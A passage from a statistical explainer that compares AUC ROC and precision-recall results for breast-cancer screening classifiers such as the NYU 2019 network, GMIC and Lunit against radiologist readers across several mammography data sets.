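The gap in AUC ROC is large in practical terms. The average reader scored about 306 of the 1,378 cancer-free breasts higher than a typical cancer, counting ties as half, while the network scored about 171 higher. Guessing would give an AUC PR of 0.043. The average reader's AUC PR was 8.5 times that, and the network's was 7.4 times.

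### The claim of equal accuracy

In the introduction to their preprint, Wu and colleagues wrote that the network was as accurate as radiologists on both measures. This understates the network's performance on AUC ROC and is only loosely true for AUC PR. The network's AUC PR was within the readers' range and within one standard deviation of their average, but about 13% below that average.

To show that two scores are equivalent, researchers need to set the largest difference they would tolerate and then show that the likely difference is smaller. Wu and colleagues did not do this for either measure. The standard deviations measure how much the readers differed from one another, not how much the gap might change with another set of 62 cancers.

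The inclusion of a resident and a student among the readers can explain little of the network's lead on AUC ROC. Even if those two both had the lowest scores in the reported ranges, the 12 attending radiologists would average only 0.790 on AUC ROC and 0.384 on AUC PR. The network would still be well ahead on AUC ROC and would be further behind on AUC PR.

The October 2019 journal version has the same scores for the network, the readers and their combinations. It corrects the number of malignant breasts in a footnote from 38 to 62 and drops the sentence about equal accuracy on both measures. Its abstract still calls the network "as accurate as experienced radiologists", while its discussion describes the network's performance as stronger than theirs on this task. Of the two measures, only AUC ROC supports the stronger wording.

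The reader-study exams and the full test set are both reported to contain 62 malignant breasts and 356 with benign findings, but eight biopsied exams from the test set must have gone into the practice round. One pair of totals is therefore slightly wrong, though not by enough to affect the comparison.

News coverage mostly overlooked the AUC PR result. In *AI and radiologists*, Ridley answered "yes" to the question of whether an algorithm can read screening mammograms as accurately as experts, though the table below that answer included the network's lower AUC PR. NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, announced that the network and radiologists together had identified cancer with about 90% accuracy. This figure probably comes from the combination's AUC ROC of 0.891, which is not a percentage of correct diagnoses. Calling all 1,440 breasts healthy would have given a correct diagnosis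 for 96% of them.

### A second network on the same readings

Shen and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images*, tested a newer network, the globally-aware multiple instance classifier (GMIC), against the same 14 sets of readings. GMIC first runs a small network over the whole image to pick out a few regions. A second network examines those regions in detail, and GMIC combines the two results. It can learn to choose these regions without outlines of the lesions.

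GMIC scored 0.891 on AUC ROC and 0.39 on AUC PR. That is 2.6 standard deviations above the average reader on the first measure and 0.5 above on the second, although the best reader, at 0.453, was still well ahead on AUC PR. The reversal therefore came from the 2019 network in particular and is not something that happens with every neural network. (When Stadnick and colleagues later re-ran both networks on these exams, the 2019 network's scores were much lower than the original ones.)

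GMIC's AUC ROC was only 0.015 higher than the 2019 network's, but its AUC PR was about 0.07 higher. One would expect this pattern if most of the improvement was among the breasts that the network scored as most suspicious.

### Precision at the readers' operating points

Shen and colleagues also compared yes-or-no decisions. The average reader had a sensitivity of 62.1% and a specificity of 85.2%. At the same sensitivity, GMIC's specificity was 90%. A majority vote of the 14 readers had a sensitivity of 76.8% and a specificity of 94.6%. At that sensitivity, GMIC's specificity was 83.6%.

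With 62 cancers and 1,378 cancer-free breasts, these figures convert to precision:

| | Cancers flagged | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reader | 38.5 | 204 | 16% |
| GMIC at the same sensitivity | 38.5 | 138 | 22% |
| Majority vote of 14 readers | 47.6 | 74 | 39% |
| GMIC at the same sensitivity | 47.6 | 226 | 17% |

The average reader's count can be a fraction because it is an average across 14 readers. The vote's count should be a whole number, but 76.8% of 62 cancers is not, so the published percentage is not a simple share of those cancers and the last two rows are approximate.

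GMIC found as many cancers as the average reader with about a third fewer false positives, but it had about three times as many false positives as the readers' majority vote. A classifier can be more precise than a typical reader and much less precise than the same readers as a group. Individual readers flag different healthy breasts, and a vote cancels many of those mistakes. No screening programme could have 14 people read every exam, so the vote is a demanding standard and not a realistic alternative to the classifier.

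The average reader had lower sensitivity and specificity than US radiologists in everyday screening, probably because the NYU set had more difficult exams and its readers were not making real decisions about whom to call back. As on any enriched set, the precision figures are useful only for comparing the readers with the network.

### Where individual readers were more precise

At 62.1% sensitivity, GMIC was more precise than the average reader, so any advantage for readers must be at other sensitivities. Every reader had a lower AUC ROC than the 2019 network, so if a reader had a higher AUC PR, that reader's curve must cross the network's. AUC PR gives more weight to low sensitivity, so such a reader probably did better than the network there, among the breasts the reader found most suspicious.

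The two areas allow a rough estimate of where the curves cross. Suppose that scores follow bell curves, and that the scores of cancer-free breasts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To produce the average reader's two areas, the scores of cancers would need a mean of about 1.41 and a standard deviation of 1.55. For the 2019 network, they would need a mean of 1.57 and a standard deviation of 0.92. The precision of each would then be:

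| Sensitivity | Average reader | 2019 network |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 49% |
| 40% | 34% | 34% |
| 60% | 15% | 23% |
| 80% | 7% | 14% |

On this estimate, the curves cross at about 40% sensitivity, with 25 cancers detected and 50 false positives. The readers do better than the network when each flags fewer than about 75 breasts, and worse when each flags more. For GMIC, the same calculation gives a crossing at about 30% sensitivity.

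The readers' scores for cancers are more spread out, the same pattern that made the curves cross in the earlier examples. The network seldom ranked a cancer near the bottom, which raised its AUC ROC, but it also ranked more healthy breasts near the top than the readers did.

The estimate is close to the published operating points. At the average reader's specificity of 85.2%, it predicts a sensitivity of 59%, against the reported 62.1%. For GMIC, it predicts specificities of 92% and 84% at the two sensitivities, against the reported 90% and 83.6%. It probably overstates the readers' performance at the very top of the ranking, because they gave at least two benign breasts average scores of 70% or more. If so, the readers' advantage must extend further down the ranking to produce the same AUC PR, and the true crossing may be somewhat above 40%. Real scores also don't follow smooth bell curves,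 since readers tended to choose values that correspond to BI-RADS categories.

### Combining one reader with a network

Wu and colleagues created hybrids by combining each reader's probability p with the network's probability q:

hybrid score = λp + (1 − λ)q

Here λ is the weight on the reader. With λ = 0.5, this is the simple average. Shen and colleagues did the same with GMIC. The hybrid figures below are averages over the 14 readers:

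| | AUC ROC | AUC PR |
|---|---|---|
| Average reader | 0.778 | 0.364 |
| 2019 network | 0.876 | 0.318 |
| Hybrids with the 2019 network | 0.891 | 0.431 |
| GMIC | 0.891 | 0.39 |
| Hybrids with GMIC | 0.892 | 0.449 |

Adding a reader to GMIC left AUC ROC almost unchanged but raised AUC PR by about 0.06. Someone who looked only at AUC ROC would miss the reader's contribution. Adding a reader to the 2019 network raised AUC PR by 0.113, and the average hybrid came close to the best individual reader.

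A hybrid improves the top of the ranking when the reader and the network give high scores to different healthy breasts. In the preprint's supplement, Wu and colleagues describe nine breasts that the network confidently got wrong or on which it strongly disagreed with the readers:

| Biopsy result | Network | Average of 14 readers | Average of the 14 hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.997 | 0.699 | 0.85 |
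| Benign | 0.735 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Benign | 0.709 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Benign | 0.124 | 0.763 | 0.44 |
| Cancer | 0.702 | 0.978 | 0.84 |
| Cancer | 0.590 | 0.071 | 0.33 |
| Cancer | 0.210 | 0.459 | 0.33 |
| Cancer | 0.068 | 0.176 | 0.12 |
| Cancer | 0.044 | 0.698 | 0.37 |

The network ranked the cancer with a score of 0.702 below three benign breasts. The readers were confident that two of those were harmless, so the hybrids ranked both far below the cancer. But the network and the readers both rated the third benign breast as highly suspicious, so averaging their scores could not correct the error.

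Some of the disagreements have plausible explanations. Ten of the 14 readers gave the cancer that the network scored at 0.044 a probability above 50%. It looked highly suspicious only in the side view, and Wu and colleagues thought the network still had trouble combining information from several images. No reader gave the cancer that the network scored at 0.590 a probability above 30%. That breast also contained a small benign mass, and Wu and colleagues suggest that tired readers may not fully consider every finding when there are several. These are hand-picked cases, so they illustrate how a hybrid can help but not how often each kind of error occurred.

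For hybrids with the 2019 network, Shen and colleagues report that the best weight on the reader was 0.34 for AUC ROC and 0.59 for AUC PR. The best hybrid therefore gave more weight to the network when measured by AUC ROC and more to the reader when measured by AUC PR. This fits the estimate that the network ranked the whole set better, while the readers ranked the most suspicious breasts better.

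Wu and colleagues used equal weights because they had no separate data for tuning λ to each reader. The best weight varied a lot between readers, with stronger readers needing less weight on the network. With a suitable weight, every reader improved on both AUC ROC and AUC PR, but choosing the weight on the same exams used for scoring overstates the improvement.

A hybrid score also depends on the scale of the two sets of scores, as well as their rankings. If a network's probabilities all doubled, its own AUC ROC and AUC PR would stay the same, but it would have more influence on the average. Researchers calculated the hybrids afterwards and the readers never saw the network's output, so the study did not test how a radiologist would respond to a high score on a breast that looked harmless.

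### Adding the network to a group of readers

Wu and colleagues also averaged the probabilities of all 14 readers and combined that average with the 2019 network's score, giving the network as much weight as all the readers together. Adding the network raised the group's AUC ROC but lowered its AUC PR. With that much weight, the network's false alarms moved ahead of some cancers that the group had ranked near the top. Wu and colleagues concluded that the network could help a group of radiologists far less than it could help one working alone.

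## Open classifiers tested on seven data sets

The developers trained both NYU networks on NYU mammograms, so the reader study did not show how well either would work on exams from elsewhere. Stadnick and colleagues collected five openly available classifiers, including these two, in a "meta-repository" and ran them on seven data sets from five countries, calculating both AUC ROC and AUC PR each time. The two measures rank 13 of 141 pairs of classifiers in opposite order, and 12 of those 13 pairs come from the four data sets in which cancer is rarest.

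### The classifiers and the data

Hospitals often cannot share mammograms for legal and ethical reasons, so Stadnick and colleagues proposed sharing classifiers instead. Each classifier comes in a software container with its trained weights and everything else it needs to run, so hospitals can test it on their own private images.

The collection includes the 2019 network of Wu and colleagues under the name DMV-CNN (deep multi-view convolutional neural network). It also includes GMIC and a close relative, GLAM (Global-Local Activation Maps), which was designed to outline lesions in finer detail. The other two classifiers come from outside NYU. End2end's developers started with a classifier of small image patches and then extended it to the whole image. Faster R-CNN, adapted from a general object-detection network, picks out suspicious areas and classifies them as benign, malignant or negative.

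Two of the five classifiers were tested in two versions, making seven configurations. One version of End2end was trained on the DDSM data set, and the other was trained further on the INbreast data set. GMIC was tested as a single network and as an ensemble of five.

| Data set | Source | Exams | Exams with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU test set | New York, 2017 | 14,148 | 61 (0.4%) |
| CSAW-CC | Karolinska University Hospital, Sweden | 23,395 | 524 (2.2%) |
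| NYU reader set | Part of the NYU test set | 720 | 60 (8.3%) |
| OPTIMAM | Three UK screening sites | 11,633 | 1,198 (10.3%) |
| INbreast (test part) | A hospital in Portugal | 31 | 15 (48%) |
| DDSM (test part) | Several US institutions, scanned film | 188 | 92 (49%) |
| CMMD | Several Chinese institutions | 1,775 | 1,310 (74%) |

Stadnick and colleagues scored each breast as one case and calculated both areas directly from the rankings, without fitting a smooth curve. They also gave a 95% bootstrap interval for every area, which shows how much the area might change with a different sample of similar women. To calculate the interval, a computer draws cases at random from the data set, putting each back after drawing it, until it has a new sample of the same size. It then recalculates the area. It repeats this 2,000 times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

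### The seven configurations against the 14 readers

Only the NYU reader set has radiologists' scores to compare with.

| | AUC ROC (95% interval) | AUC PR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GMIC, ensemble | 0.881 (0.836–0.920) | 0.401 (0.271–0.538) |
| GMIC, single | 0.857 (0.802–0.902) | 0.342 (0.229–0.487) |
| GLAM | 0.853 (0.809–0.894) | 0.229 (0.137–0.339) |
| DMV-CNN | 0.779 (0.719–0.838) | 0.158 (0.101–0.255) |
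| Faster R-CNN | 0.714 (0.643–0.784) | 0.227 (0.125–0.341) |
| End2end (INbreast) | 0.586 (0.506–0.669) | 0.138 (0.069–0.229) |
| End2end (DDSM) | 0.454 (0.377–0.536) | 0.038 (0.027–0.051) |
| Average reader | 0.778 | 0.364 |
| Range of readers | 0.705–0.860 | 0.244–0.453 |

GLAM, both versions of GMIC and (by 0.001) DMV-CNN have a higher AUC ROC than the average reader. Only the GMIC ensemble has a higher AUC PR than the average reader. Five of the seven configurations beat at least one reader on AUC ROC, compared with two on AUC PR.

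GLAM's performance relative to the readers differs most between the two metrics. Its AUC ROC is only 0.007 below the best reader's, but its AUC PR is below the weakest reader's. In standard deviations of the readers' scores, GLAM is 1.7 above the average reader on AUC ROC and 2.7 below on AUC PR. The gap is smaller for the 2019 network's original scores, which were 2.3 above and 0.9 below.

The bell-curve method used earlier for the 2019 network gives a rough estimate of where GLAM does worse than the average reader. At 20% sensitivity, GLAM's estimated precision is about 33%, against 73% for the reader. The two are about equal at 50% sensitivity, and at 80% GLAM's precision is higher, at 12% against 7%. GLAM seldom gives a cancer a very low score, but it ranks too many cancer-free breasts near the top.

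For GLAM and both versions of GMIC, the whole AUC ROC interval is above the readers' average of 0.778, which is good evidence that they beat the average reader on that measure. The other five configurations, including GLAM, have AUC PR intervals entirely below the readers' average of 0.364, which is good evidence that they fall short on AUC PR. No configuration has an AUC PR interval entirely above 0.364. The GMIC ensemble's interval starts at 0.271, so its lead could easily be chance. This is only a rough guide, because comparing the intervals with the readers' averages treats those averages as fixed, and they would also change with a different set of cancers.

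The three NYU classifiers also had an advantage on the NYU reader set because they had trained on NYU exams. Stadnick and colleagues found that classifiers generally did best on data similar to their training data. End2end's DDSM version had an AUC ROC of 0.904 on the DDSM test exams but 0.454, slightly worse than guessing, on the NYU reader set. The GMIC ensemble scored 0.881 on the NYU reader set and 0.610 on DDSM. But it also had the highest scores on both measures on CSAW-CC, OPTIMAM and CMMD, which none of the classifiers had trained on, so its lead over the other classifiers is not only due to familiar data. No readers scored those exams, so it is unknown whether the GMIC ensemble would keep its lead over radiologists in Sweden, Britain or China.

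### Why the 2019 network scores lower than before

DMV-CNN had an AUC ROC of 0.779 and an AUC PR of 0.158, compared with 0.876 and 0.318 on the same exams in the original study. The difference is mostly due to the studies using different versions of the network.

DMV-CNN normally needs all four views, and some exams in the other data sets lack at least one. Stadnick and colleagues therefore used a version that reads one image at a time, and according to their usage notes, they used it on every data set, including NYU's. Wu and colleagues warn in their code's documentation that this version performs worse than the four-view one. Their script for it produces two scores for each image, one with heatmaps and one without.

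Wu and colleagues had tested these variants on the full NYU test set and on its biopsied breasts alone, so it is possible to see what each change costs in AUC ROC:

| Version of the 2019 network | Full test set | Biopsied breasts only |
|---|---|---|
| Four views, heatmaps, ensemble of five | 0.895 | 0.850 |
| One image at a time, heatmaps, ensemble of five | 0.885 | 0.821 |
| One image at a time, heatmaps, single network | 0.875 | 0.812 |
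| One image at a time, no heatmaps, single network | 0.830 | 0.740 |

On the full test set, reading one image at a time lowers the AUC by 0.010, using a single network instead of the ensemble lowers it by another 0.010, and removing the heatmaps lowers it by 0.045. Stadnick and colleagues report 0.824 for DMV-CNN on this set, which is close to the last row. They do not say whether they used the heatmaps, but when Wu and colleagues retrained single networks with heatmaps, the results varied by only about 0.001 around 0.875. The meta-repository's figures therefore very probably come from a single network without heatmaps.

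This would also explain why the network's AUC ROC fell more on the reader set (by 0.097) than on the full test set (by 0.071). The weaker version is particularly poor at distinguishing cancers from benign lesions. From the first row of the table to the last, AUC ROC falls by 0.065 on the full test set and by 0.110 on biopsied breasts, which make up a much larger share of the reader set than of the full test set. There is no similar breakdown for AUC PR, so it is not known how much each change contributed to its fall from 0.318 to 0.158.

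GMIC's results were much easier to reproduce. On the reader set, the ensemble had an AUC ROC of 0.881 and an AUC PR of 0.401, close to the 0.891 and 0.39 reported in *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images*. On the full test set, its AUC ROC was 0.918, compared with the 0.93 originally reported. The DMV-CNN row is best read as the score of a weaker model related to the 2019 network, and the original figures are still the right ones for comparing that network with the readers.

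### The same cancers among 20 times as many cancer-free breasts

The NYU reader set and the full test set contain almost the same 62 cancers, but the number of cancer-free breasts rises from 1,378 in the reader set to about 28,234 in the full set, so prevalence drops from 4.3% of breasts to 0.22%. Running the same classifiers on both sets is therefore a natural experiment on how extra cancer-free breasts affect AUC ROC and AUC PR.

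In the table, the last two columns divide AUC PR by the score expected from guessing.

| | AUC ROC, reader set | AUC ROC, full set | AUC PR, reader set | AUC PR, full set | Times guessing, reader set | Times guessing, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMIC, ensemble | 0.881 | 0.918 | 0.401 | 0.118 | 9.3 | 54 |
| GMIC, single | 0.857 | 0.901 | 0.342 | 0.116 | 7.9 | 53 |
| GLAM | 0.853 | 0.887 | 0.229 | 0.019 | 5.3 | 8.7 |
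| DMV-CNN | 0.779 | 0.824 | 0.158 | 0.027 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.714 | 0.749 | 0.227 | 0.033 | 5.3 | 15 |
| End2end (INbreast) | 0.586 | 0.608 | 0.138 | 0.045 | 3.2 | 21 |
| End2end (DDSM) | 0.454 | 0.475 | 0.038 | 0.002 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

AUC ROC rose and AUC PR fell for every configuration. The GMIC ensemble's AUC ROC rose from 0.881 to 0.918, while its AUC PR fell from 0.401 to 0.118. The ensemble gave the same scores to the breasts that appeared in both sets, so these changes do not mean it became better or worse at finding cancer.

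AUC ROC rose because the added breasts were easier to classify. Nearly all came from women who had not had a biopsy. Breasts with a benign biopsied lesion and no cancer made up about a quarter of the cancer-free breasts in the reader set, but only 1.2% in the full set. Wu and colleagues explain that adding easy cancer-free cases increases false positives more slowly than the total number of cancer-free cases, so the false positive rate falls at every level of sensitivity.

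On the reader set, the GMIC ensemble ranked an average of 164 of the 1,378 cancer-free breasts (11.9%) above a given breast with cancer. On the full set, it ranked an average of about 2,315 of 28,234 (8.2%) above one. The full set had about 20 times as many cancer-free breasts, but only about 14 times as many ranked above a given cancer. For the added breasts alone, the ensemble's AUC ROC works out at about 0.92.

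AUC PR fell because there were 14 times as many false positives for the same cancers, so most flags were wrong except at the highest thresholds.

The bell-curve method can roughly separate the effect of lower prevalence from the effect of adding easier breasts. If the added breasts had been as difficult as those in the reader set, the ensemble's AUC ROC would have stayed at 0.881 and its AUC PR would have fallen to about 0.07, or 30 times the value for guessing. The actual AUC PR was 0.118, or 54 times the value for guessing. By this estimate, the lower prevalence caused the fall and the easier breasts offset a small part of it. The size of that offset is very uncertain because the interval for 0.118 runs from 0.059 to 0.212.

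Dividing AUC PR by the guessing score does not make it comparable between the two sets, because a perfect score is 23 times guessing on the reader set and 456 times on the full set. The GMIC ensemble's increase from 9 to 54 times guessing therefore does not mean that it did six times better, or even that it got closer to a perfect score.

These shifts are large enough to distort a comparison with radiologists. Comparing the ensemble's AUC ROC of 0.918 on the full set with the readers' 0.778 would exaggerate its lead, because the readers had a more difficult mix of exams. Its AUC PR of 0.118 on the full set would make it look far worse than the readers, who scored 0.364, although it scored slightly higher than they did on the same exams.

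### How the ranking changed

The seven configurations rank in the same order on AUC ROC in both NYU sets. On AUC PR, GLAM drops from third on the reader set to sixth on the full set, while End2end's INbreast version rises from sixth to third. As a result, the two measures rank the middle four configurations on the full set in opposite orders. Across GLAM, DMV-CNN, Faster R-CNN and End2end's INbreast version, in that order, AUC ROC falls from 0.887 to 0.608 while AUC PR rises from 0.019 to 0.045.

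End2end (INbreast) came third on AUC PR despite an AUC ROC of 0.608. Multiplying AUC PR by 62, the number of cancers, gives roughly the sum of the precisions at each cancer's position in the ranking. For End2end (INbreast), the sum is about 2.8. A cancer at the very top contributes 1, so two or three cancers at or near the top of the list of 28,296 breasts could account for almost the whole score. The rest could be scattered nearly at random, which would be consistent with its AUC ROC.

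GLAM's sum is about 1.2. It ranked most cancers much higher than End2end did, but usually still behind hundreds or thousands of cancer-free breasts, where precision is close to zero. Moving one of those cancers to first place would have raised GLAM's AUC PR by about 0.016, nearly doubling it. The order of these four classifiers on AUC PR therefore depends on a few women.

### Reversals on all seven data sets

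The seven configurations form 21 pairs to compare on every data set except DDSM. DDSM has 15 pairs because Stadnick and colleagues left out Faster R-CNN, whose developers had trained it on all of DDSM.

| Data set | Exams with cancer | Pairs in opposite order | Configurations involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU test set | 0.4% | 6 of 21 | All pairs among GLAM, DMV-CNN, Faster R-CNN and End2end (INbreast) |
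| CSAW-CC | 2.2% | 2 of 21 | GLAM with DMV-CNN, GLAM with End2end (INbreast) |
| NYU reader set | 8.3% | 1 of 21 | DMV-CNN with Faster R-CNN |
| OPTIMAM | 10.3% | 3 of 21 | All pairs among DMV-CNN, GLAM and Faster R-CNN |
| INbreast | 48% | 0 of 21 | |
| DDSM | 49% | 1 of 15 | DMV-CNN with GLAM |
| CMMD | 74% | 0 of 21 | |

GLAM is in 8 of the 13 reversed pairs, and neither version of GMIC is in any of them. On the NYU sets, CSAW-CC, OPTIMAM and CMMD, the ensemble came first and the single network second on both measures, so the choice of measure would not have changed which classifier looked best.

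Counting reversals misses cases in which two classifiers nearly tie on one measure but differ widely on the other. On CSAW-CC, Faster R-CNN and GLAM scored 0.909 and 0.904 on AUC ROC, but 0.369 and 0.173 on AUC PR. The intervals around the two AUC PR values are far apart. Someone choosing between these classifiers on AUC ROC alone would miss a twofold difference in average precision.

### Prevalence, case mix and noise

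Mathematically, reversals should be more common when cancer is rare, and the results broadly fit this. In the four data sets where about a tenth of exams or fewer showed cancer, 12 of 84 pairs (14%) are in opposite order, compared with 1 of 57 (2%) in the other three. But the data sets differ in many ways besides prevalence, and some of the reversals may be due to chance.

OPTIMAM is the clearest exception to a simple link between prevalence and reversals, since it had more reversals than the NYU reader set even though cancer was more common in OPTIMAM. Stadnick and colleagues' exam counts suggest that about 5% of the breasts had cancer, if each woman with cancer had it in one breast. The share among the breasts they scored may have been higher, because End2end's DDSM version had an AUC PR of 0.266 there with an AUC ROC of only 0.592. A classifier that weak would normally reach that AUC PR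 only if the prevalence were about 20%.

Case mix also changes the ROC curves themselves. In DDSM, INbreast and CMMD, every exam without cancer had a benign lesion, so a classifier mainly has to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. In the NYU test set, 98% of the exams without cancer had not led to a biopsy, so the task is closer to finding an abnormality among normal breasts. A classifier may be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

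The data sets also differ in which cancers they include. For CSAW-CC, Stadnick and colleagues kept only cancers detected at screening and left out those that surfaced between rounds. A radiologist had already seen something suspicious in each of these women, which probably helps explain why the GMIC ensemble's AUC ROC was higher on CSAW-CC, at 0.943, than on either NYU set. Image brightness varies too. The average pixel intensity, which End2end needs as a setting for each data set, ranges from 18 on CMMD to 52 on DDSM.

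Noise also complicates the comparison. On the full NYU test set, the AUC PR intervals of the four middle configurations all overlap. The interval is 0.011 to 0.033 for GLAM and 0.014 to 0.087 for End2end (INbreast). Their AUC ROC intervals are far apart, so GLAM is clearly better on that measure, but their order on AUC PR could be different with a different sample of 62 cancers. The single reversal on DDSM is even weaker evidence, because both classifiers performed close to chance.

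Only one of the 13 reversed pairs has non-overlapping intervals on both measures. It is the pair of DMV-CNN and Faster R-CNN on OPTIMAM, where DMV-CNN had the higher AUC ROC (0.767 to 0.730) and Faster R-CNN had the higher AUC PR (0.512 to 0.462). OPTIMAM has far more cancers than the NYU sets, so its intervals are narrow. The same two classifiers are also reversed on both NYU sets, which makes chance a less likely explanation. On CSAW-CC, INbreast and CMMD, Faster R-CNN was ahead on both measures.

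Two classifiers may differ in performance even when their intervals overlap. Both classifiers in each pair scored the same breasts, so a difficult sample would tend to lower both scores together. Bootstrapping the difference between the scores would be a better test and might confirm some of the other reversals, but Stadnick and colleagues give intervals only for individual scores. One could isolate the effect of prevalence by leaving the cancers in a single data set unchanged and giving more and more weight to the cancer-free breasts, much as the prostate-cancer example did by copying the healthy men's data.

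### Later tests of open classifiers

Velarde, Lin and colleagues, in *Robustness of deep networks for mammography*, tested four publicly available classifiers on four data sets: INbreast, CMMD, an updated version of DDSM, and OMI-DB (also called OPTIMAM). They reproduced the published results wherever the original test data were available. The best classifier, which had an AUC ROC of 0.88 on NYU data, scored 0.9 on CMMD. Stadnick and colleagues had found a best score of 0.831 on CMMD, but the two figures may not be comparable, since Velarde and colleagues had a sample of 826 and the earlier test used 1,775 exams.

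In the meta-repository's results, DDSM, INbreast and CMMD have one reversed pair in total. These are also the easiest sets for researchers to obtain, while OPTIMAM and CSAW-CC require an access request and the NYU images are private. A research group that tested classifiers only on the three public sets could find that AUC ROC and AUC PR almost always ranked them the same way. It would see little sign that the ranking might change in a screening clinic, where fewer than one exam in a hundred shows cancer.

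## Reader studies that report only ROC results

Most reader studies report AUC ROC, sensitivity and specificity but no precision-recall curve. In *Robust breast cancer detection in mammography and digital breast tomosynthesis*, Lotter, Diab and colleagues (2021) prefer ROC analysis because it does not depend on the ratio of cancers to cancer-free exams and because it compares performance at every possible callback rate.

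In these studies, the classifier usually has a higher AUC ROC than the average reader, and sometimes a higher one than every reader. This doesn't establish how it compares on AUC PR, because the 2019 NYU network beat all 14 of its readers on AUC ROC but scored below their average on AUC PR. The published sensitivities and specificities allow a partial check, because each pair can be converted to a precision.

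### Comparisons from 2019 to 2021

Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues ran a classifier on nine data sets from earlier reader studies, which included readings by 101 radiologists in total. Radboudumc (2019), a Dutch university hospital, reports an AUC ROC of 0.840 for the classifier and 0.814 for the average radiologist. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.003 to 0.055, so the classifier might have been very slightly worse or clearly better. The researchers concluded only that it was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a set margin. It scored higher than 62 of the 101 radiologists (61.4%).

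In 2020, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues reported a much larger lead in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*. Six US radiologists read 500 exams, of which 125 (25%) came from women diagnosed with cancer within 27 months, 125 from women with a negative biopsy and 250 from women who had no biopsy. Google's classifier had a higher AUC ROC than all six readers and was 0.115 above their average (interval 0.055 to 0.175). The readers could see the woman's age, history and earlier mammograms where available, while the classifier had only the latest images. But not all six had specialist training in breast imaging, and McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that more specialised readers might have done better.

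Lotter and colleagues recruited five radiologists who did have that training and worked full-time in breast imaging. The exams came from a Massachusetts health system that had supplied no data for training the classifier. The main test used 131 exams with cancers that radiologists had caught at screening and 154 cancer-free exams, a prevalence of 46%. The classifier's AUC ROC was 0.945. The readers' AUC ROCs ranged from 0.736 to 0.891 and averaged 0.833.

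A harder test used 120 earlier exams from the same women, taken 12 to 24 months before the ones that revealed the cancer. Radiologists had read all of these as normal. With the same 154 cancer-free exams, the readers had AUC ROCs between 0.594 and 0.694, and the classifier had 0.765. The classifier beat all five readers, and every combination of two or more of them, in both tests. GMIC, in contrast, had scored well below a majority vote of the 14 NYU readers.

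At a specificity of 90%, Lotter and colleagues' classifier flagged 45.8% of the exams taken before women were diagnosed with cancer. This fell to 37% when its most suspicious spot had to be in the correct breast, and to 28% when the spot had to be in the correct quarter of the breast. Some exams therefore counted as early detections even though the classifier's most suspicious spot was in the wrong place. When both the classifier and the readers had to identify the correct quarter, the classifier's lead over the average reader on these exams was no longer statistically significant.

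### Precision at each reader's threshold

Lotter and colleagues published each reader's sensitivity and specificity, along with the classifier's specificity at the same sensitivity. In the main test, with 131 cancers and 154 cancer-free exams, these figures convert to the following counts and precisions:

| Reader | AUC ROC | Sensitivity | False positives, reader | False positives, classifier | Precision, reader | Precision, classifier |
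|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.736 | 49.6% | 6 | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.849 | 85.5% | 49 | 16 | 70% | 88% |
| 3 | 0.870 | 86.3% | 47 | 18 | 71% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.891 | 94.7% | 74 | 41 | 63% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.817 | 93.9% | 79 | 36 | 61% | 77% |

Reader 1 had the lowest AUC ROC and the highest precision. This reader called back far fewer women than the others, which raises precision but misses more cancers. The scoring method also lowered this reader's AUC ROC. Lotter and colleagues gave a score of 0 to every exam that a reader would not call back, which erased any ranking among those exams, and Reader 1 had the most of them. The yes-or-no decisions alone would have given this reader an AUC ROC of 0.729, almost the same as the reported 0.736.

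The classifier was more precise than every reader at that reader's sensitivity. But four of the five comparisons are at sensitivities above 85%, and AUC PR gives most weight to the low-sensitivity end of the curve. Only the comparison with reader 1 comes near that end, and it depends on few false positives, one for the classifier and six for the reader. In the test with earlier exams, the classifier's sensitivity at reader 1's specificity was 6.7 percentage points higher than the reader's, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

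A set of 154 cancer-free exams is also too small to estimate reliably how precise a classifier would be near the top of its ranking in ordinary screening. If 0.8% of exams showed cancer and the classifier matched reader 1's sensitivity, its estimated precision would be 100% with no false positives among the 154 exams, 38% with one, and 24% with two.

### The British quality-assurance test

Taib and colleagues included far more readers. Staff who read mammograms for the British screening programme must regularly take a test called PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening). Each test set contains exams from 60 women. The researchers used ten sets from 2012 to 2023, for a total of 1,200 breasts. Of these, 318 (27%) had cancer, 55 had a benign finding and 827 were normal.

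The 1,258 readers were 692 radiologists, 501 radiographers with advanced training and 65 breast clinicians (doctors who specialise in breast disease but not in radiology). They completed 7,015 readings of a 60-exam set. The classifier, Lunit Insight MMG, processed the same exams in 2023, and its developer had not used any of them for training.

| | AUC ROC by breast | AUC ROC by lesion |
|---|---|---|
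| Classifier (95% interval) | 0.942 (0.927–0.956) | 0.929 (0.911–0.946) |
| Average reader | 0.878 | 0.851 |

The classifier was ahead of the readers by 0.064 when a flag on the correct breast was enough, and by 0.078 when the mark had to be on the tumour. The gap widened because the stricter rule lowered the readers' scores more than the classifier's. However, Taib and colleagues ignored any other marks in a breast with cancer because these might have been undetected tumours, so a reader or classifier that found the tumour was not penalised for also marking harmless spots.

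The classifier failed to mark 13 of the 328 tumours. Most of these were hard for people too, with a median of 62.6% of readers missing them. In another breast, the classifier marked the tumour but scored it 7, below the callback threshold of 10, and gave 15 to a spot that few or no readers had marked. Only 9% of readers missed that tumour, but scoring by breast still counts the classifier as correct in this case.

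At the developer's threshold, the difference in sensitivity between the classifier (88.7%) and the average reader (87.5%) was well within chance, but the difference in specificity (87.4% and 79.2%) was not. The classifier's advantage was therefore almost entirely that it produced fewer false positives, 111 compared with the average reader's 184.

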